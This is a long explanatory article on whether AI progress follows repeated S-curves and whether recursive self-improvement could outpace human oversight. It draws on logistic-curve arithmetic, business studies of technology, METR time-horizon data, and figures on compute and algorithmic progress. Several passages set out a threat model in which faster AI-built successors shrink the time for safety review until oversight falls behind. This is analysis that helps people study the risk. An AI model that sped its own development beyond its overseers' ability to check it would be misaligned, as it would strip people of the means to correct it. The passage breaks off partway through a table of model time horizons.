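# Does AI Progress Follow Repeated S-Curves, and Could Self-Improving AI Outrun Human Oversight?

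## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do things that otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter, writing software or proving a theorem. The best-known systems today are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. They have improved so fast that forecasting their progress over the next few years has become its own field of study.

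Two claims about AI progress recur in the field. The first is that AI advances in repeated S-curves. An S-curve is growth that starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows as it nears a ceiling. Many technologies seem to have improved along such a curve until a newer technology began its own. The second claim is that AI progress could become too fast for the people who check and regulate AI to follow. AI systems already do part of the work of building AI systems, and progress could reach that speed if they come to do most of it. Writers often treat the two claims as one, though getting from one to the other takes several steps of argument.

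### The argument in four steps

1. Every method of building AI levels off sooner or later.
2. New methods take over from old ones, so overall progress continues.
3. AI itself begins to supply the new methods.
4. The cycle then runs faster than people can check its results.

Evidence on the levelling off and the takeovers comes from the history of earlier technologies, the methods that AI researchers have used and dropped, and the curves that researchers fit to AI test results. Researchers study whether AI can supply new methods through economic models, experiments with programs that rewrite themselves, tests that give AI models research tasks, and figures that AI companies collect about their own work. The claim about checking depends on how fast reviewers read what AI produces and how fast lawmakers act.

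Any step can fail while the others hold. If AI never learns to come up with new methods, human researchers could still replace each method with the next, as they always have, and progress would continue at roughly its old pace. If no new method is found once the present one reaches its limit, AI may be a superb research assistant and still only bring the old method to that limit sooner. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this second possibility. The exponential trends in the company's own data could turn out to be S-curves, and getting past the bend might take a replacement for the Transformer, the neural network design that all current leading models use. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, partly because none of the curves it measures has bent so far. That is weak evidence, since an S-curve shows no bend in its early stretch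 either.

In the claim about checking, oversight means the checking, testing and regulating that let people notice and correct what AI systems or their makers do. If AI speeds up checking as much as it speeds up research, oversight keeps pace. Oversight can also fall behind without self-improving AI, because laws and institutions tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Scholars of technology law call this the pacing problem.

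*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how self-improvement would make the pacing problem worse. A company hands coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still, and each round leaves less time to verify a model before it helps to build its successor. For example, a six-week safety review would take up about a quarter of the time between models if they came every six months, and all of it if they came every six weeks.

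### The logistic curve

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

y = L / (1 + e^(-k(t - m)))

Here y is the quantity that grows, t is time, e is about 2.718 and L is the ceiling. The midpoint m is when y reaches half of L, and a larger k makes the climb steeper. If L = 100, k = 1 per year and m = 5 years, y is 0.7 at the start, 12 after three years, 50 after five, 88 after seven and 99 after ten. Growth in points per year is fastest at m, which mathematicians call the inflection point.

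Equivalently, y grows at the rate k × y × (1 − y/L). The first part, k × y, is exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant factor per unit of time, like savings at compound interest. The second part, (1 − y/L), slows that growth, since it is close to 1 while y is small and falls to zero as y approaches L. Early on, therefore, a logistic curve is almost the same as an exponential, and the ceiling has almost no effect on the data.

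For example, a second curve with a ceiling of 1,000, a midpoint of 7.3 years and the same k of 1 stands at 5.0 after two years, against 4.7 for the curve with a ceiling of 100. After five years the two stand at 91 and 50, and after ten at 937 and 99. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not fit logistic curves to its own results because, when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

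Successive S-curves don't always add up to a staircase. Suppose each new method has a ceiling ten times as high as the previous method's and arrives five years later. The table shows the sum of four such methods, with k = 1 throughout and midpoints at years 5, 10, 15 and 20.

| Year | Method A (ceiling 10) | Method B (ceiling 100) | Method C (ceiling 1,000) | Method D (ceiling 10,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
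| 5 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 67 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 99.3 | 500.0 | 66.9 | 676 |

The total grows about twelvefold between years 5 and 10, because no older method adds to the first row, and tenfold between years 10 and 15. In a long series the factor is exactly ten, because every five years each method reaches the point where its predecessor stood, at ten times the size. The total therefore grows exponentially, doubling every year and a half, although every method levels off. The growth is slightly uneven. At year 12.5, halfway between two midpoints, the total is 184, about 14 per cent below a smooth exponential, but ordinary measurement noise could easily hide a dip of that size. A steady exponential in the total is thus compatible with underlying S-curves but does not prove that they are there.

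The steady growth depends on assuming that each ceiling is ten times the last and that new methods arrive five years apart. The formula doesn't guarantee either assumption. If each ceiling were only double the last, the total would double every five years. If the gaps between methods lengthened, growth would slow.

AI that supplies new methods would matter because it could shorten the gaps. If each gap were four-fifths as long as the one before (five years, then four, then 3.2), the gaps would never add up to more than 25 years, however many there were. An endless run of tenfold gains cannot happen within 25 years in the real world, so something would have to lengthen the gaps or shrink the gains before then.

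### Units of progress

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers have had to invent some. METR proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which an AI model's chance of success falls to 50 per cent. To estimate it, METR times paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity on a set of tasks and runs the model on the same tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

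A time horizon of two hours means that a model can replace two hours of human labour at a 50 per cent success rate. Thomas Kwa explained in a note for METR (2026) that it does not mean the model works alone for two hours, and that models usually finish much faster than people do. METR needs at least a week or two to evaluate one model. By November 2026, the capabilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

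The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Anthropic has an internal version, AECI, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used it to track the company's models over time. Such an index ranks models well enough, but it is much less certain that ten points near the top represent the same gain as ten points near the bottom, and the shape of any curve depends on this. Scores on a single benchmark with a maximum of 100 per cent will also flatten as they approach it, even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

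Compute is the computing power that companies use to train models, run them or test research ideas. Algorithmic progress means better methods that give the same capability with less compute. Their effects multiply, so a company that triples its compute and halves the compute needed for a given result has, in effect, six times as much compute. Most of what AI can contribute to its own development is algorithmic progress, because a model can propose and test a training method in days but cannot speed up chip production in the same way.

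Since late 2024, companies have trained reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a success. A computer can often confirm a success automatically, for instance by running tests on a program the model wrote. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls o1 OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reasoning models are the latest candidate for a new S-curve in AI, though the gains may be uneven across fields. Where Epoch AI found that progress had sped up, the gains were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can most easily check an answer.

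### Assisted research and full self-improvement

In AI-assisted AI research, AI does part of the work of building better AI while people direct it. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI designs and builds its own successor without people, and each generation improves the next. Leading companies now do AI-assisted research every day. RSI had not happened when Anthropic published its essay, which called it "not inevitable". After METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported that human researchers remained in control of the process.

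Not everyone uses the words this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines RSI as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. By that definition RSI is well under way, though OpenAI adds that people are still central to the work and that the company should not be read as intending to pursue full RSI. Much of the public dispute over whether self-improvement has "begun" arises because speakers use different definitions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *Quickly, There's No Time* that RSI has no single starting moment, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point at which people are increasingly out of the loop and progress feeds on itself. METR (2026), reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, noted that AI research can speed up substantially before it is fully automated. Oversight could therefore fall behind while people still direct every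 project.

Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the idea of self-improving AI, asks what the "self" refers to. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he argues that an improvement loop needs a signal that separates better from worse, and something that can change the signal when it stops being useful. In coding, automatic tests provide such a signal. In other areas, people still do most of the judging, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models lag well behind people in choosing goals. But it argues that big ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that progress between them consists mostly of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models now do well.

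In the tenfold example, AI that speeds up only the incremental work raises k, so each method reaches its ceiling sooner. If new methods still arrive every five years, the total still grows tenfold every five years, but in sharper steps. For the long-run pace to rise, AI has to produce the next method sooner or raise its ceiling. Anthropic's reply is strongest if new methods grow out of incremental work, and weakest if they depend on rare ideas that only people have supplied so far.

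### An explosion can level off

The classic statement of the self-improvement argument is the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good favoured building one early, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so. But he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

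If Good's premises hold, each machine can design a better one, but the improvements could shrink or grow from one generation to the next. If a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with an ability of 150, and each later gain is half the previous one, abilities run 150, 175, 187.5 and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but none reaches 200. If each machine is instead 50% better than its maker, abilities run 150, 225, 337.5 and so on, without limit.

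The logistic curve also contains a feedback loop. Its k × y term makes the quantity grow faster the more there is of it. In an epidemic, for example, each infected person infects others, and cases multiply until few people remain to catch the disease. Growth in the early part of an S-curve can be arbitrarily fast, so a forecaster who expects an S-curve and one who expects an intelligence explosion may be describing the same curve but disagree about how high the ceiling is and how quickly growth will approach it.

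Views differ on the height of the S-curve. Anthropic expects that under full self-improvement the pace would depend on how much compute the AI systems had and how quickly they found more efficient algorithms, which suggests that chips and electricity would set the limit. Salvaggio expects a closed loop to lose momentum much earlier, because copies of one model share the same training and keep converging on the same ideas. He compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

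For oversight, how fast AI improves can matter more than how much it improves. A tenfold gain over ten years gives a legislature time to pass a law, see how it works and amend it. The same gain over eight months, even if followed by a permanent plateau, could be complete before a bill had left committee.

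## S-curves in earlier technologies and in the methods behind AI

Long before anyone plotted AI test scores, business scholars studied whether old technologies level off and new ones take over. The expectation that AI will keep moving from one method to the next rests partly on their work. Their studies give fairly good evidence that technologies level off, but much weaker evidence that a replacement arrives on time, or at all.

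### Foster's S-curve and Christensen's disk drives

Richard Foster, a director at the consulting firm McKinsey, popularised the S-curve in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the money and effort that firms had put into it. Early spending brings little improvement because engineers are still learning what matters. Progress then speeds up, but near the technology's physical limit each further improvement costs more than the last. One of his cases was the cord inside car tyres, which manufacturers made first from cotton, then rayon, nylon and polyester. Foster was mainly interested in how firms behaved. Established companies tended to keep spending at the top of the old curve while newcomers started up the next one. He did not choose his cases systematically, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often.

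Foster's horizontal axis is effort, while most AI charts use time. If every doubling of total effort adds ten points to a machine's performance, returns fall steeply, because each ten-point gain takes as much effort as all the effort before it. But if firms double their total effort every year, performance plotted against time rises in a straight line, ten points a year, and the falling returns become visible only when total effort stops doubling. AI companies have multiplied their spending on compute for years, so a chart may show steady progress even if a method yields less and less per dollar.

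Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School examined Foster's idea in two 1992 papers on the disk drive industry. In the first, he found that individual components, such as the heads that read and write data, followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different points for different firms. Hitachi, for example, went on improving ferrite heads well after IBM had moved to a newer type. Christensen concluded that forecasting that a technology is mature can itself slow progress, because managers who expect a limit move their engineers elsewhere. Firms that switched early to new components gained no advantage over firms that kept improving the old ones.

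In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen turned to architecture, the way the components fit together, where the big changes were to smaller disk drives. Newcomers did have an advantage in these changes, but he thought the usual drawing of one S-curve crossing another misrepresented what had happened. Smaller drives were at first worse on the measures that existing customers cared about, and they sold to new customers, such as makers of desktop computers. A chart with a single measure of performance would have shown the new design as a failure while it was taking hold. Christensen studied only one industry, though in unusual detail.

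### Steps and waits

The widest test of the pattern is *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005), which used performance data on 14 technologies in four markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors and printers. Sood and Tellis argued that earlier work was circular, because calling a technology "mature" when its curve flattens and "new" when a fresh curve begins makes successive S-curves appear by definition. They instead defined each technology by the scientific principle it used, before looking at its performance.

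In the data, performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped, and stayed flat again, rather than following a single S-curve. The performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed. In lighting, gas discharge lamps stagnated for years and fell behind arc discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved sharply and regained the lead, so its long plateau had not meant that it had reached its limit.

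Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this finding into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, in which a technology makes a jump of uncertain size after a wait of uncertain length. When they compared it with rival models on 25 technologies in six markets, it predicted better than smooth growth curves. They also found that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did not hold in other markets.

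The 14 technologies did not advance at regular intervals or by regular amounts, which undermines calculations of AI progress that assume regularly spaced S-curves with regular gains. However, the sample is small and includes only physical products, such as lamps, and software can change faster.

### Accelerating returns and plain extrapolation

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil argued that whenever a technology nears a barrier, people invent another that gets past it, and that these shifts come at an increasing rate. His main evidence was the number of calculations per second that $1,000 could buy during the twentieth century, as computing moved from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. By his figures, this number doubled every three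 years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Computing power per dollar therefore grew faster than exponentially, even though each technology levelled off. Extending the curve, he predicted a "singularity", a rupture in human history caused by technological change, in about 2045.

Kurzweil's series is evidence that successive S-curves can accelerate for a century, but only weak evidence that they usually do. He chose computing after it had become the most successful case in the history of technology, and he chose the five technologies after each had beaten its rivals. A similar chart for lighting, drawn midway through the stagnation of gas discharge lamps, would have looked quite different.

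J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond took a more neutral approach in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They assembled the historical costs of 53 technologies, pretended to stand at each past year in turn, extended the recent trend, and compared the forecast with what happened next. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it falls at some average rate plus random shocks that never wash out. In the simplest version, the typical size of the forecast error is

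σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data behind the estimate. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having estimated the average rate on limited data, and it dominates at long range. With five years of data, the error is about 3.2σ at five years, 5.5σ at ten and 10σ at twenty. Farmer and Lafond also allowed shocks to persist from one year to the next, which widens the errors further.

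The formula matched the actual errors well across very different technologies. Simple extrapolation therefore works in the limited sense that forecasters can estimate its likely error in advance. But Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs showed a clear trend, so we can learn little from their result about products that stalled from the outset. AI also lacks long records, and reasoning models have existed for only about two years. With two years of data, the formula gives an error of 2σ for a forecast two years ahead and 3.5σ for one four years ahead.

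Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that people who predict growth will level off are often less accurate than people who extend the trend. For example, successive editions of the World Energy Outlook predicted that yearly additions of solar power were about to stop growing, but they grew again each year. People in these disputes agree that growth eventually stops, but they misjudge when.

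When nothing is known about the causes of a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. If AI's current era of scaling began in 2019, it is seven years old, so it has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another seven years and a 2/9, or 22 per cent, chance of ending within two. Alexander prefers a model of the causes where one exists.

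### The airspeed record

Aviation shows why the causes are worth knowing. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official airspeed record, 41 km/h, in 1906, and propeller aircraft raised it to 755 km/h by 1939. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and piston-engined aircraft have added only about 100 km/h since 1939. Jet aircraft held the record by 1945, and an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft set the current record of 3,530 km/h in July 1976. At that speed its engines worked partly as ramjets, which use the aircraft's own motion to compress the air.

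Up to 1976 the airspeed record fits the textbook picture of successive S-curves, doubling about every 11 years for 70 years. It has not been broken in the 50 years since. At the earlier pace it would now be about 85,000 km/h, twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. Under Lindy's law, the chance of the trend ending within a year of 1976 would have been about 1 in 71, but an aerospace engineer could have explained that ramjets were close to their limit.

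A new S-curve needs funding as well as a workable idea. Aircraft faster than the SR-71 were physically possible. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at more than 7,000 km/h in 1967, although it did not qualify for the official record because a bomber carried it into the air. According to Alexander, the economic and regulatory will to build anything better was missing. Passengers did not need to cross the Atlantic in an hour, and satellites took over much of the SR-71's work.

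The analogy between aircraft and AI is weakest on demand. Beyond some point, few customers want faster aircraft. More capable AI is useful for almost any kind of work, including building better AI, so demand for it is less likely to run out. But someone still has to fund its development, and AI's costs have grown far faster than those of aircraft ever did.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning to agents

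Developers of large language models have relied on three main methods. Until about 2024 they scaled up pretraining. They then added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and have since extended both to agents, AI systems that work through long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

In pretraining, a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers track how well it predicts using the loss, or log-perplexity. This is the average, over a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 per cent.

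Companies used to keep these figures secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them for 13 of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Because each company tests on its own data, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

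OpenAI's loss curve looks at first like that of a method reaching its limit. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023, then barely changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He infers that, apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

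In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the newer pace, compared with nearly three years at the older one. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation. The later line, though, covers less than a year and rests on only a few models.

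In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation that pretraining never levelled off. GPT-4.5 supports this view, since it reached a lower loss than its contemporaries while the rest of the line was flat. More pretraining still worked, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Christensen saw something similar in disk drives, where progress slowed because the engineers had moved elsewhere. The flat stretch followed by a jump also resembles the pattern Sood and Tellis found in lamps more than a single S-curve.

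The shape of the curve may be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI concedes its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but raises another possible distortion. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, to one with a larger vocabulary. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a better model could show the same loss per token as its predecessor. That could have hidden some progress in 2023 and 2024, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026, long after the change.

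Reinforcement learning was the cheaper way to improve language models. In *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025), Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had "finally worked" in these models, though he thought this had been conclusively shown only in competitive programming and mathematics. He said that agents working for long periods were still at an early, unreliable stage, but he expected real software engineering agents by the end of 2025.

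Kaplan's comparison shows how much the new method added. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137, so o3 beat a model with clearly better pretraining. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal losses. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

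Nobody has yet shown that reinforcement learning is levelling off, though there is a good argument that it should slow. It began as a tiny part of training, so companies could scale it up quickly. If it took 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining and a company raised that tenfold every six months, the two would be equal after a year. From then on, reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. Some forecasters therefore expected progress to return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027. The capability measures published up to November 2026 show no such slowdown.

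Progress at the leading edge of AI sped up in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, according to both Epoch AI and *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous blogger. nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and attributes this speed-up to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed none then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's models improved at a fairly steady rate before and after its single speed-up. Many observers credit Anthropic's to coding agents that help its researchers, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, a single change of method looks like two accelerations because the companies made it at different times. The data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges.

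Whether agents count as a new method depends on the definition. They use the same Transformer design, pretraining and reinforcement learning as reasoning models, applied to longer tasks with tools. AI since GPT-3 might count as a single technology that has improved in steps under Sood and Tellis's test, which looks for a distinct scientific principle, but it has gone through two or three technologies if they are distinguished by what drove the gains. The claim that AI has already completed several S-curves therefore depends partly on labelling, and it is a poor basis for predicting that the next curve will arrive on schedule.

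Pachocki expects another jump from pretraining. When OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in research on pretraining methods as soon as 2027, because people in the field have often missed simple insights for years. He grants that this research depends more than mathematics does on experiments, which take compute and time even when the idea is good.

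### How fast the inputs are growing

Figures for the growth of AI compute vary widely because they measure different things. The table lists the main ones alongside the estimate for algorithmic progress.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Capacity of the largest single AI data centre | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |
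| Compute used to train the largest language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| Capability gained per unit of training compute | 6-fold | estimate from 2025 |

The first figure comes from Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI and dates from October 2026. By the same measure, chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth fits a one-off surge in 2023 followed by a slower exponential better than it fits an S-curve. If sales followed a logistic curve, they would have been at about half their ceiling once growth had halved on a logarithmic scale, and could at most have doubled from there. They have since grown more than sixfold in two years. Epoch AI found hints of further slowing, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, ships in volume.

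The data centre figure is converted from Epoch AI's estimate that record capacity doubles every seven months. The training figure, also from Epoch AI, has a 90 per cent confidence range of four- to sixfold. The largest training run in that data used about 5 × 10^26 operations and produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025.

Leading companies can increase their compute faster than the supply of chips grows only by taking a larger share of that supply, and they had room to do so at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI then used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. If a company with an eighth of the world's compute grew fivefold a year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year and reach 100 per cent after three years. Five companies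 that together started with half would reach 100 per cent in one year. Companies can therefore sustain growth above that of supply only for a few years at most, or by moving compute from other uses into training.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because it isn't sold in units. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They used estimates of each model's training compute to work out how much of the improvement came from extra compute, and attributed the rest to better software. According to Epoch AI's summary, the training compute a developer needs to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year, halving roughly every four and a half months.

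The sixfold figure includes all progress not explained by training compute. Better training data and improved ways of running reinforcement learning therefore count as algorithmic progress, even if a company simply paid for them. The figure also depends on outside estimates of compute, and Anthropic has reported that estimates for its models were too high. According to Faisal's account of the disclosure, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than a fifth of the figure for Grok 4 a year earlier. If the estimates that Ho and colleagues used for recent models were also too high, algorithmic progress was faster than sixfold.

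Kaplan goes further, arguing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Published growth rates moderately support this. Because compute and efficiency multiply, their contributions add on a logarithmic scale. If training compute grows fivefold and efficiency sixfold, algorithms supply about 53 per cent of the total growth. If compute grows only 2.5-fold, in line with chip sales, they supply about 66 per cent. The online essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of perhaps 60 to 80 per cent.

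If most AI progress now comes from better algorithms, a limit on compute would slow progress without stopping it. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Economists use models to estimate how much a compute shortage would hold back self-improving AI.

### Power, chips, data and money

The best-known attempt to locate the ceilings is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. They estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030. Electric power was the tightest constraint, at about 2 × 10^29 operations, followed by chip production at about 9 × 10^29 and data at about 2 × 10^30. These estimates are two years old and have wide ranges. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025, it would reach the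 power limit in spring 2029, the chip limit about a year later and the data limit in autumn 2030. If growth instead starts from 10^26 operations in late 2026, which is nearer to what Anthropic reports, the largest run would not reach the power limit until 2031.

The power available for AI depends on sites and grid connections as much as on total supply. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, and Epoch AI estimates its cost at $35 billion. A company can spread one training run over several sites, which reduces the power needed at each site but not the total demand on the grid.

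Chip supply could limit growth before power does, at least for the fastest-growing companies. By the arithmetic above, the leading developers would have no more chips to take from other buyers by around 2028 or sooner, and their compute could then grow only as fast as chip factories expand. That would still be rapid growth by the standards of most industries, but the compute curve would become less steep even without any failure in AI research.

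The case for a data ceiling has weakened. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, yet OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling faster than before. Developers have also found a partial substitute in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own practice material. As Alexander points out, nobody knows how long such substitutes will keep working. They work best where a computer can check the answers.

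The loss also has a floor above zero, because people do not write predictably enough for any model to predict the next word perfectly. OpenAI does not know where that floor lies. If it were 0.70, a fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove 40 per cent of the avoidable error, but only 10 per cent if it were 0.40. Pachocki expects the loss curve to flatten as models approach the floor, and each small improvement to then reflect a larger advance in ability. A flattening loss curve would therefore be an unreliable sign that AI progress was levelling off.

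Money is the limit that AI growth is on course to reach first. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, these companies can expand only by borrowing, raising new capital, running down savings or earning much more from AI. If the capacity of the largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about 11 times as large in two years. At New Carlisle's cost per unit of computing power, such a site would cost about $380 billion. Cheaper chips would reduce that, perhaps by a lot, but investors would still have to believe in the returns, and their belief can change within a quarter.

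## Curves fitted to measurements of AI capability

Shortages of power, chips or money would slow AI progress at some point. Researchers measure what successive models can do and fit curves to the results to find out whether progress is already slowing. METR's chart of time horizons is the best-known example, and much of the dispute over the shape of AI progress is about how to interpret it.

### How METR computes a time horizon

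METR bases its estimates on timed attempts at a set of tasks by paid professionals, usually about four attempts per task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a version with 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. METR had no valid timings for 29 per cent of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

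Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task of length t, and METR estimates α and β from the model's results. A stronger model has a higher α, and a higher β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). This logistic curve relates the probability of success to task length, not calendar time, and does not assume that AI progress follows an S-curve.

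Suppose α = 3 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. The time horizon is then 2^5, or 32 minutes. The model succeeds about 77 per cent of the time on eight-minute tasks and 24 per cent of the time on two-hour tasks. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 shortens the horizon to about six and a half minutes. Real models show a similar gap. GPT-5's horizon falls from 2 hours 17 minutes to 25 minutes at 80 per cent, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published its results.

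Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on a log scale means exponential growth. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method does not force the horizons into a steady trend.

### A shorter doubling time

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues at METR published the first trend in March 2025. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted a possible speed-up in 2024. That July, METR found broadly similar rates on nine other benchmarks, in fields including mathematics, robotics and self-driving. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means tenfold growth in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

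The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
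|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
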